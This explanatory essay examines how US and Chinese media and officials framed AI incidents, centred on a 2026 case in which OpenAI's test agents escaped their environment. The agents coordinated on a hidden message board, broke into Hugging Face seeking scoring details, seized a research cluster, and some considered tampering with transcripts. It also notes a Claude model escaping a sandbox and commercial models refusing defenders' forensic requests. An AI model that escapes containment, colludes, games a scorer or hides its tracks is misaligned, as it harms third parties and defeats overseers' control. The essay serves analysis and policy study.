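# How AI Safety Incidents Become Contested Narratives in Great-Power Rivalry

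## What an AI incident is and what rivals dispute about it

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or nearly causes it. Regulators, courts or the companies concerned deal with many of these events locally. Others become foreign policy issues, chiefly when the developer is American or Chinese, because the two governments see AI as a contest between them and interpret each other's failures as part of it. Officials, companies and newspapers on the two sides then publish conflicting accounts of the same event.

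The mismatch matters in practice because governments that mean to warn each other about AI incidents need some common idea of what an incident is, and Western regulators alone have several definitions. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Two months later, public statements still did not explain who would staff this channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

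### Incidents, near misses and loss of control

Discussions of AI incidents usually start with the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States but not China. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If the harm is plausible but has not happened, the OECD calls the event a "hazard". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares competing definitions and shows that the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes alleged harms and near harms. This broader definition is more useful for studying disputes because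 rivals argue over near misses as readily as over actual damage.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a near miss as an unplanned event that caused no loss but could have done so under different conditions. If a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself, wipes a shop's live order records, the event is an incident, but it is a near miss if an engineer restores a backup before the shop opens.

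Laws differ on which incidents must be reported. The EU AI Act sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting "serious incidents", which require actual harm. California's SB 53, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. But the same law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company can therefore truthfully deny having had a reportable incident even when a newspaper has accurately reported that an incident occurred.

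In everyday use, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot stop it promptly. An agent told to test one firm's network would qualify if it moved on to other firms' machines and kept going for hours while its operators tried to halt it. Many specialists reserve the term for far graver cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues reviewed the competing definitions for the research organisation Apollo Research and found no consensus. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes, how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to interrupt. Their scale runs from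 "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, through "bounded" loss of control, which they can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, to "strict" loss of control, for which the example is human extinction. They worry that loose use of the term will produce false alarms. Rivals also face a temptation to describe the other side's deviation in words that readers associate with catastrophe.

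A security dispute is a quarrel between states or firms over hostile use, theft or copying of AI. One example is an American company's complaint that a Chinese competitor used the American model's outputs to train its own, a practice called distillation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) distinguishes safety work, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security work, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders. A security report therefore involves an attacker and a victim, while a safety report need not involve an attacker, so the choice of label goes some way towards assigning blame. Some events fit both descriptions. When agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the event was a containment failure for OpenAI and an intrusion for Hugging Face. The OECD's list of harms includes breaches of intellectual property law,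 so a copied model could arguably be counted as an AI incident.

### Attribution, framing and the four questions

Attribution is the judgment of who or what caused an incident, together with the evidence for that judgment. In public attribution, a government or company openly names the party it holds responsible. Attribution is politicised when the government or company seeks political gain by naming a culprit, or refusing to name one, in a way the evidence doesn't support.

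Framing is the choice of which facts, causes and remedies an account emphasizes. Two accounts can frame the same incident differently and both be accurate. Suppose a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and uses it to hack an American hospital. One newspaper might write about the hospital's outdated software and another about the danger of Chinese AI.

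Accounts of an incident part on four questions:

1. What happened? This covers the sequence of events, the damage, and whether the system failed by itself or somebody misused it.
2. Who is responsible? Candidates include the developer, the company that put the system to work, an outside attacker and a state behind the attacker.
3. What does the incident show about the country or company involved? The answer may be carelessness, hostile intent, technical weakness, or nothing in particular.
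4. What should follow? Proposals range from a software fix to sanctions, export controls or a joint inquiry.

Logs and forensic work can in principle settle the first question and much of the second. The third requires generalising, usually from one case, and the fourth depends on interests as much as on facts. But people often work backwards from the fourth question to the first. A government that already wants export controls imposed or lifted has answered the fourth before anything goes wrong, which gives it a motive to shade its answer to the first. Disagreement alone does not prove bad faith. Sidhu and colleagues observe that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes for that reason.

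### Who gives the accounts

The developer usually knows the most about an incident and has the most to lose, since it may lose customers, be sued or face new regulation. An account in which a skilled foreign attacker did the damage harms the developer less than one in which its own safeguards failed. American developers also have a standing reason to talk about national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines the major AI companies' responses to the federal government's request for comments on its AI Action Plan, and finds the national-security framing throughout. OpenAI, for example, urged a plan that would "strengthen American national security".

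The victim wants compensation and an accurate record, but full disclosure would expose its weaknesses, and the company it would have to blame may be its supplier. Outside investigators, such as auditors, academics and security firms, rely on a reputation for accuracy and independence, but they can lose access if the developer stops cooperating. Some security firms also sell protection against the threats they describe.

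Governments can use a rival's incident to argue for restrictions or bigger budgets. An incident at home puts them on the defensive, and proving an accusation against another country may mean revealing how their intelligence services learned of it. State media, the outlets that a government or ruling party owns or directs, answer to officials who have a stake in the third and fourth questions. Commercial media depend on readers and speed, and in the first days their reporters may have only company statements and anonymous officials to rely on. The OECD's incident monitor compiles its cases from media reports, so a one-sided first story can remain in its data after news coverage ends.

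### Why AI invites dispute

Most of the evidence of an AI incident is on company servers. An investigator would want records of how users interacted with the system, what actions its agents took, how their permissions changed and who inside the company approved the design. Sidhu and colleagues find that laws and standards leave most of the monitoring to the firms that develop or deploy the system. Those firms work from the data they can access, which excludes some evidence held by cloud providers and by companies that build on the model. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A foreign government must trust the developer's account or guess what happened. Even an honest developer cannot easily prove its account is true without disclosing logs that contain users' data and trade secrets.

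AI also has both commercial and military uses. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis, explains the rivalry by how easily a state can tell a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. This is hard with AI, so an accident with a commercial model also gives a clue to what the rival's armed forces may have. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that observers may mistake a malfunction for an attack where trust is low. AI systems act so fast that officials have little time to find out which it was. Xiao cites no case in which this has happened, and is writing to urge people to stop talking about a race. The mechanism is still plausible, because it requires only missing evidence and a suspicious observer.

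Language makes matters worse because English has two words where Chinese has one. English speakers use "safety" for protection against harm in general and "security" when they have an adversary in mind, while Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) makes this point in a comment on Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that shows English usage is shifting too. The English text of *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, uses "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of an earlier white paper from a Chinese think tank uses "security" in the title. A Chinese official who proposes talks on AI *anquan* may mean systems that fail, systems under attack, or both, and the interpreter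 has to choose between "safety" and "security".

The word also has a political side. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which terms occur near each other in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* had more connections than any other term and was most closely linked to "stability". In the American texts, "safety" was most closely linked to "robustness", an engineering term for working properly under stress. Guo and Zhang conclude that the governments use a shared vocabulary for different things. The evidence for the central place of *anquan* is stronger than the evidence for the American link. Their method slides a 15-word window along the text, so it counts a single use of a word about 15 times. "Robustness" has a total count of 15 in the American texts, so its link to "safety" may rest on one sentence.

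China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) also supports the political reading of *anquan*. Using Chinese standards from March 2025 as an example, it argues that the Communist Party's political goals are central to how the state understands AI safety. Under that understanding, Beijing can treat a chatbot's answer to a forbidden political question as an *anquan* failure, even though Washington would not consider it an incident.

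### Securitisation

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), in *Security*, developed the concept of securitisation, the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that an issue may lie outside politics or belong to ordinary politics, with public debate and the usual procedures. To lift it beyond those procedures, somebody with authority must declare that something with a legitimate claim to survive, often the state, faces an existential threat, and a relevant audience must accept the declaration. Until the audience accepts it, the declaration is only a "securitising move". For example, a minister might announce that a faulty foreign model is part of a plan to cripple the power grid and demand a ban without the normal hearings, but the move fails if parliament does not accept the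 claim.

The theory explains how people come to accept a threat, but not whether the threat is real. That matters in the American-Chinese case, where some serious writers argue that the danger is real and others that interested parties exaggerate it. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews 62 academic publications that use the phrase, along with policy documents. Writers who accept the narrative point to AI's military uses and to competition between political systems. Critics answer that it helps American technology firms and defence contractors win lighter regulation and public money, and that China's capabilities do not warrant it. Some of the figures behind the point about capabilities are out of date. One critic counted 61 notable machine-learning models from the United States and 15 from China, but that was before the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 reopened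 the argument in early 2025.

Scholars also differ on who is securitising AI. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argues that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public, at the risk of turning its AI industry inward. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the story of a race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The two claims are compatible because Zeng describes a domestic campaign about AI in general, while Ó hÉigeartaigh describes a specific story about geopolitical dominance. China may still feel compelled to race if that story becomes widely accepted.

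Securitisation research's distinction between threats and risks is especially useful for analysing incidents. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded 25 American texts by officials, technical organisations and news media. Some of the government texts described threats, identifying an adversary, stressing urgency and arguing for exceptional measures. Others, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, mostly described risks, which have diffuse causes and are handled by precautionary regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk because they expect it to support longer-lasting cooperation, but 25 texts from one country cannot test that forecast. Their framework also connects threat language with secrecy, which can obstruct the investigation of an incident. If officials classify the logs in the name of national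 survival, outside investigators lose the material they need to establish what happened.

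## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and its competing accounts

After the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, the developer let outsiders read its logs, but the public waited almost six weeks for their findings. Hugging Face hosts a large public library of AI models and datasets. Over several days in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No human ordered the attack. Both companies are American, but China became part of the story because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), to work out what the agents had done. Within about a week, American and Chinese newspapers were citing that choice as evidence about whose AI is safer.

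### From disclosure to admission

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July. It reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets and had notified law enforcement. It could not identify the attacker or say whether the attacker's model was a commercial one with its safeguards broken or an open-weight one with none.

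OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. According to the programmer Simon Willison's timeline, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether the breach affected OpenAI. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating an attack on its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in that investigation, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were looking at the same incident.

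On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) admitted that two of its models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and the other was a more capable "pre-release model". The title of the statement described the two companies as "partnering" to address a security incident. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark built from real software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI said the models had been trying to get its answers. The next day the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, drawing on three news agencies, reported that OpenAI had said its models "went rogue" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI's statement did not use the word "rogue" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal.

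Parts of OpenAI's account changed over the following weeks. An update on 28 July described the "pre-release model" as an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. The difference mattered commercially because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week to press for a quick rollout of the company's latest model. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) described that model as the one that had just hacked Hugging Face. In its update, OpenAI denied that any model planned for upcoming release had taken part.

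The account of how OpenAI discovered the activity also changed. On 21 July OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. According to Axios, Reuters' sources said OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. OpenAI's later timeline is consistent with the sources' account, since it dates the security alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. OpenAI's first statement was accurate about its own network, but it could easily have led readers to conclude that OpenAI caught the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

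Pressure for a fuller account came mostly from within the American AI industry. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives wanted more detail and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. The company now promised a technical report, but gave no date. A day later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

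### The reports of 26 August

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

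OpenAI's summary helps explain why so many agents were looking for a way to cheat. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also disclosed that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what these observations meant, and testing resumed.

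The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. In July both companies had described an attempt to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce answers and mainly sought information on how the test was scored, because they assumed a scorer would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI confirmed that its version of the test ran no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

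The independent report is good evidence of how the agents behaved during the attack, but it is no evidence either way on whether OpenAI was negligent. The outside investigators took no payment, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. Because there was so much material, they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text, and it did remove some context on how the research model was trained and used. The terms also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, and what the agents did inside OpenAI's network after 13 July. OpenAI's own report is the main source on that last point, which is serious because agents gained full administrator access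 to a research cluster on 19 July.

### What GLM-5.2 did

The claim about the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, began as two paragraphs in Hugging Face's disclosure. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion. Staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions with commercial frontier models. Those models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own servers. In hours rather than days, this produced a timeline, a list of the credentials the intruder had touched and a way to separate real damage from decoys.

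Hugging Face's disclosure did not mention that GLM-5.2 was Chinese or that the other models were American. It contrasted models that a supplier hosts with models that a defender can run on its own machines, and added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But its opening paragraph said that the company had "detected and dissected" the attack largely with its own AI, without distinguishing detection from analysis, and much of the press did the same.

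Press accounts differed on how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) distinguished the detection of the breach from the later analysis. In the trade press, SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* correctly described the model's role as investigation, while SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) described it as fighting the attacker. Fortune (2026), also on 20 July, reported that the company had used a Chinese-built model "to detect the attack and understand its scope". Three days later, Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said GLM-5.2 was used "to detect and respond to the breach". WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models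 gone rogue* described it as combating the intrusion, and the headline of TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2* said it "contained" the OpenAI model.

Hugging Face's leaders had encouraged this account. In a post on X, Delangue called GLM-5.2 "a key part of our defense". Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that staff used the model to analyse the attack and were "able to contain it very quickly using this model", a remark that the newsletter ChinaTalk later quoted. OpenAI gave a similar account in its admission, crediting Hugging Face with having begun "containment and forensic reconstruction with their own open-source models".

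Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster, corrected this account after reading both August reports closely. He wrote that he had not "seen evidence that open source models provided any significant real-time defense". ChinaTalk quoted him and concluded that GLM-5.2 had mostly helped with the investigation afterwards. In an interview with Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, Patel defended open models, rejecting the idea that the incident justified banning them and saying that having independent models around was probably a net good. But his finding is weaker than it looks, because METR and Redwood studied OpenAI's agents and had no mandate to examine Hugging Face's defence. Their report would not be expected to contain much about GLM-5.2.

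Hugging Face's own technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July, provides better evidence. *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes it at length. The timeline describes GLM-5.2 as a tool for deciphering what the agents had encrypted. According to the timeline, the company's engineers recovered the agents' logs during their "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion". Hugging Face therefore obtained the main material for the analysis when it was already removing the intruder.

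The attack had also partly subsided on its own. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator the researchers had identified, and that activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The agents had found little there that would help them fool the scorer. Hugging Face's security staff still had to remove the agents, but a headline saying that one model contained another omits this decline.

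Jernite's remark can be read more generously. Security staff count cancelling stolen credentials and rebuilding affected machines as containment, and GLM-5.2 had listed which credentials the intruder touched, so it may well have sped up that work. It is therefore accurate to say that GLM-5.2 investigated the breach, and plausible that it helped with the clean-up. Nothing published supports the claim that it stopped the breach. The claim that it detected the breach would be true only if Hugging Face's monitoring system also ran on GLM-5.2, which the company has never said.

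### Which models refused, and why

Later accounts also simplified the other half of the story, in which American models refused to help. Hugging Face used the plurals "frontier models" and "providers" and named none. Fortune mentioned one unnamed model from one leading American company, and Sherman likewise referred to a single "third US company". The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, wrote of "several US AI models".

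Accounts differ on whether the models were really unavailable. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give vetted security teams access with fewer restrictions. The blogger thezvi argues that Hugging Face passed these up out of loyalty to open-source culture, then blamed the closed models for its own lack of preparation. A Hugging Face employee who posts as merve replied on social media that joining would have taken a lot of time and tied the company to one supplier. She added that staff drew attention to the refusals because people had been calling for a ban on open models since the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3. One employee's posts don't establish what the company decided before the breach, so they fall short of the confession thezvi takes them to be. They do show that at least one person there saw the story as useful in an American policy argument. OpenAI has since admitted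 Hugging Face to its vetted programme.

Sherman makes the most careful policy argument, which is that if Washington had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American ones that refused. He accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, and asks policymakers to judge models by what they do in a given situation rather than by country. The argument still holds after the correction about GLM-5.2, because a tool that only investigates is still useful. But it depends on no equally good open-weight model being available from outside China. Hugging Face's own advice was only to keep a capable model ready to run in-house. In practice, many of the candidates are Chinese. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the platform over the past year.

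### The accounts side by side

The Global Times published its main story on 23 July. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) took the phrase "rein in" from a Reuters report of the same day about Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model against an agent built with OpenAI technology. The phrase exaggerates the model's role, since both the article and the Reuters report, as cited there, go on to say that the model analysed data. The exaggeration therefore came from a Western news agency, but the Global Times added a lesson about American AI. It quoted Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, who said the breach exposed "structural flaws" in the closed American approach, and set this beside Washington's talk of restricting Chinese models.

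ChinaTalk translated much of the other Chinese coverage. The news agency Xinhua wrote that Z.ai's model "saved the day" and quoted Zhang Yue, a professor at Shandong University, on the value of open models for a more diverse AI ecosystem. State-led channels on the social network Weibo promoted one hashtag about OpenAI losing control and another about Hugging Face turning to China for a model that would help. By contrast, a 29 August report in Science and Technology Daily, which belongs to China's science ministry, was technical in tone and focused on how to notice such behaviour in time and stop agents from amplifying one another's risks. ChinaTalk thinks the patriotic stories may not reflect an order from Beijing, since nationalist coverage also sells.

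Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, rejected the patriotic reading, telling his followers in July that the main lesson was not simply that Chinese models beat American ones. He was worried that an agent never tires, so its first ten thousand attempts can fail as long as the last succeeds. He also asked that disclosures of AI incidents separate confirmed fact from speculation and from claims that still lack evidence, a practice that would have improved that month's coverage of GLM-5.2.

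The table compares these accounts on the four questions where accounts of an incident differ. A dash means the coverage discussed above took no position on that question.

| Account | What happened? | Who is responsible? | What does it show? | What should follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Global Times | US models declined to help; a Chinese one helped "rein in" the agent | An agent built with OpenAI technology | The closed US approach is flawed | Openness, cooperation, no curbs on Chinese models |
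| Xinhua | A Chinese model "saved the day" | — | Open models have wider value | A more diverse AI ecosystem |
| Science and Technology Daily | Agents attacked without human orders | OpenAI's agents | Old security perimeters face new challenges | Faster detection, checks on agents working together |
| Weibo hashtags | OpenAI lost control; Hugging Face sought Chinese help | OpenAI | Chinese models are the safe ones, by implication | — |
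| Reuters | A Chinese model helped "rein in" the agent, then analysed data | An agent built with OpenAI technology | OpenAI noticed late, according to sources | — |
| US trade press (SC Media, SiliconANGLE) | An AI agent broke in; GLM-5.2 "investigated" or "battled" it | Unknown in the first reports | Safeguards can obstruct defenders | — |
| OpenAI | Its models evaded controls and broke into Hugging Face | Its own models, under reduced safeguards | A "warning shot" for OpenAI and the world | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment |
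| Zhou Hongyi | Tireless agents kept trying until something worked | OpenAI's agents | Attacks have become cheap | Hard limits on agents, locally run models, stricter disclosure |

After 21 July, nobody in this group disputed that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. Almost all of their disagreement is in the last two columns, and it does not divide neatly by country. Zhou drew a lesson close to Hugging Face's, and the Global Times took its best line from Reuters.

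Each company's commercial interest predicts its proposed remedy at least as well as its nationality does. OpenAI invited defenders to apply for vetted access to its models. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wanted openness and computing power. Qihoo 360 sells security software, and Zhou thinks companies will need a dedicated security agent to monitor their other agents. In August, Z.ai marketed its next model, GLM-5.3, as an "open shield" and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Attackers can also use open models, and the same article reports that some had just used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

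The most hostile Weibo hashtag is also among the more accurate. OpenAI did lose control in the everyday sense, because for days nobody there understood what the agents were doing or stopped them. It did not lose control in the stricter sense that specialists use, because staff began shutting down the test runs on 19 July and later locked the research model away. A Chinese reader of the hashtag and an American specialist could therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether OpenAI lost control.

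### After the reports

The independent investigation gave later coverage better evidence. Before it, many people thought the breach was a marketing stunt by OpenAI, as thezvi complained. That was always unlikely, because Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, and it became very hard to maintain after outsiders read about 1,300 transcripts. American reporting also shifted from the Chinese helper to OpenAI's own conduct. On the day of publication, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered both the findings and what OpenAI had still not disclosed. The newsletter Platformer, following Patel, wrote about the agents' takeover of a research cluster inside OpenAI and pointed out that METR's terms had excluded what happened there.

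OpenAI and the investigators both published Chinese translations of their reports. Three days later, Science and Technology Daily ran its sober account, which according to ChinaTalk drew heavily on both reports and Western media. The timing suggests that the translations helped, but the newspaper's reporters could have worked from the English, and Zhou had been just as careful in July without either report. The translations did at least allow Chinese readers to check newspaper stories against the originals. There is no sign that Xinhua or the Global Times withdrew anything. Mistakes also continued despite good sources. ChinaTalk told its readers that none of the agents had considered their activities unethical and that at least a fifth had wanted to tamper with their transcripts to cover their tracks. But Wijk and colleagues had found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and joined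 anyway, and that whenever agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer, not humans.

Accurate descriptions of GLM-5.2's role did become more common. By mid-August, Axios and a headline in The Next Web both said that Hugging Face had used the model to investigate the breach. But Axios had already reported this correctly on 20 July, without needing an investigation to establish it. Anyone could have checked the claim from the first day by reading two paragraphs of Hugging Face's disclosure.

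## How Chinese officials and state media present AI failures

Chinese responses to the July breach ranged from patriotic hashtags to a sober technical report, and a foreign reader could have quoted any of them as China's view. How much a Chinese article reveals about official thinking depends on who owns the outlet, who its intended readers are and whether the wording comes from the leadership.

### Which outlets carry authority

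*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the Communist Party's theory journal, and officials read it to learn how the leadership wants them to discuss a subject. Its website also publishes lighter, less authoritative commentaries. The People's Daily, the party's flagship newspaper, and Xinhua, the state news agency, give the official line to the whole country. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel under the state broadcaster CCTV, focuses on US relations, and ChinaTalk regards it as an authoritative source for Beijing's views. Ministry newspapers such as Science and Technology Daily write mostly for officials and specialists. The Global Times, a tabloid in the People's Daily group, has a Chinese edition for nationalist readers at home and an English one for foreigners, and its opinion columns are a poor guide to policy.

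A newspaper's tone can depend on whether it is covering an accident or a policy proposal. Science and Technology Daily's Chinese report on the breach in August was neutral and technical. In June its English channel had published *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), which attacked Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, for advising Washington to take tougher measures to slow Chinese AI.

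The party's propaganda departments rarely publish their instructions, so outsiders have to infer them from the wording of official texts. *Qiushi*'s website commentary of 24 July on the breach, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; Zhong Yan, 2026), shares wording with the journal's essay of 16 November, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"; Qing Yuan, 2026). In identical words, both call for laws, monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response that keep AI "always under human control", and condemn stretching "national security" to cover AI. Both cite Xi Jinping's July speech at the World AI Conference, which is probably the source of the shared sentences. Such repeated wording is good evidence of the leadership's position. The rest of either text may be the work of its author and editors.

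Nationalist commentary in commercial media reads quite differently. In July the columnist She Zongming (2026), in *奉劝Anthropic：闭海无边，开源是岸*, mocked Anthropic for staying out of an open letter in support of open-weight models. His headline adapts a Buddhist saying about sinners turning back to shore, with open source as the shore, and the column is full of film jokes. Most of his material against the company comes from Americans, including the investor David Sacks. In September the technology site TMTPost published *Anthropic之恶* ("The evil of Anthropic"), describing the company's version of AI safety in the standfirst as more and more like a business. Neither writer needed official instruction to criticize Anthropic, because the company is unpopular and its troubles attract a large Chinese audience.

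Even writers who act without orders are not free to write anything they like. Colville, Yang and colleagues explain in *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report funded by a Swedish government agency, that the party censors information and also practises "guidance of public opinion", which means selecting and shaping what people read. Attacking an American company is safe under this system and also attracts readers, so it is often impossible to tell from one article which motive was behind it. The news portal ifeng carried She's jokes about one American company and, a month later, Yuyuan Tantian's official treatise on the same company.

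### Yuyuan Tantian on the "American disease"

*Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease"), published by Yuyuan Tantian on 30 August 2026, begins with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that AI could cure most diseases and end poverty. The unnamed writer argues that a company that believes it is saving humanity will think little of taking some user data or bypassing a user's consent. In the writer's view, the US government fails to stop the company because it wants to stay ahead, and investors excuse the company because they want returns. The writer calls this combination of moral certainty and lack of restraint the "disease", and considers it the root of "closed-source America".

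Most of the evidence concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. China's industry ministry had warned that the tool could send users' location and identity markers to remote servers without their consent. In January a developer outside China had noticed it contacting a website every few seconds. The writer adds that an "automatic mode", in which a built-in classifier decides which actions are safe enough to take without asking, became the default on 14 August. These are specific complaints that outsiders can check. A further example, the setting that skips all permission checks, is much weaker because its name includes the word "dangerously" and users have to turn it on themselves. Even the good examples don't support the conclusion about Amodei's character, since many software companies with no ambition to save the world also collect too much data.

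The treatise omits the most obvious evidence, including the Hugging Face breach, on which OpenAI and the outside investigators had published their reports four days earlier. It also omits Anthropic's disclosure in April, recounted by ChinaTalk, that its model Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet. That escape would seem to support the writer's description of American frontier model development as "deformed". The most likely explanation for the omissions is that the treatise is about power, meaning who watches users, who lobbies governments and who writes the rules, rather than about systems acting by themselves.

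That choice bears on a disagreement between translators over the word *anquan*. The writer demands a line between real threats to *anquan* and mere technological competition. The newsletter Sinocism translated the word there as "security", while ChinaTalk prefers "safety" because the writer complains in the passage that American definitions will always put Chinese rivals on the "unsafe" side. The treatise gives some support to both translations. Its evidence is about backdoors and surveillance, which English speakers would call security issues, but its final proposal is about dangerous models in general.

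The proposal first calls on the two countries to agree on a scientific definition of a dangerous model, instead of leaving it to one country or company. They could then jointly test and restrict capabilities that might cause severe damage, while leaving ordinary research and commerce alone. Second, it says the United States should show that its rules bind its own companies before it asks China to limit releases or disclose risks. The United States should investigate those companies, publish how and why their products identify users, and submit to third-party audits. The writer maintains that the two sides can have a substantive discussion only after this happens.

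The first part contains a serious offer. Joint testing of dangerous capabilities is close to what many Western safety researchers want, and a definition that one competitor writes for another will not last. But the writer names no capability, threshold or tester, and the two governments would have to agree on all three. In the second part, the writer makes a fair point about reciprocity but doesn't apply it, asking nothing of Chinese developers. The proposed audit also has an odd focus, since it would settle whether Claude Code spies on its users but reveal nothing about whether a model might break out of a test.

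### *Qiushi* on systems that escape human control

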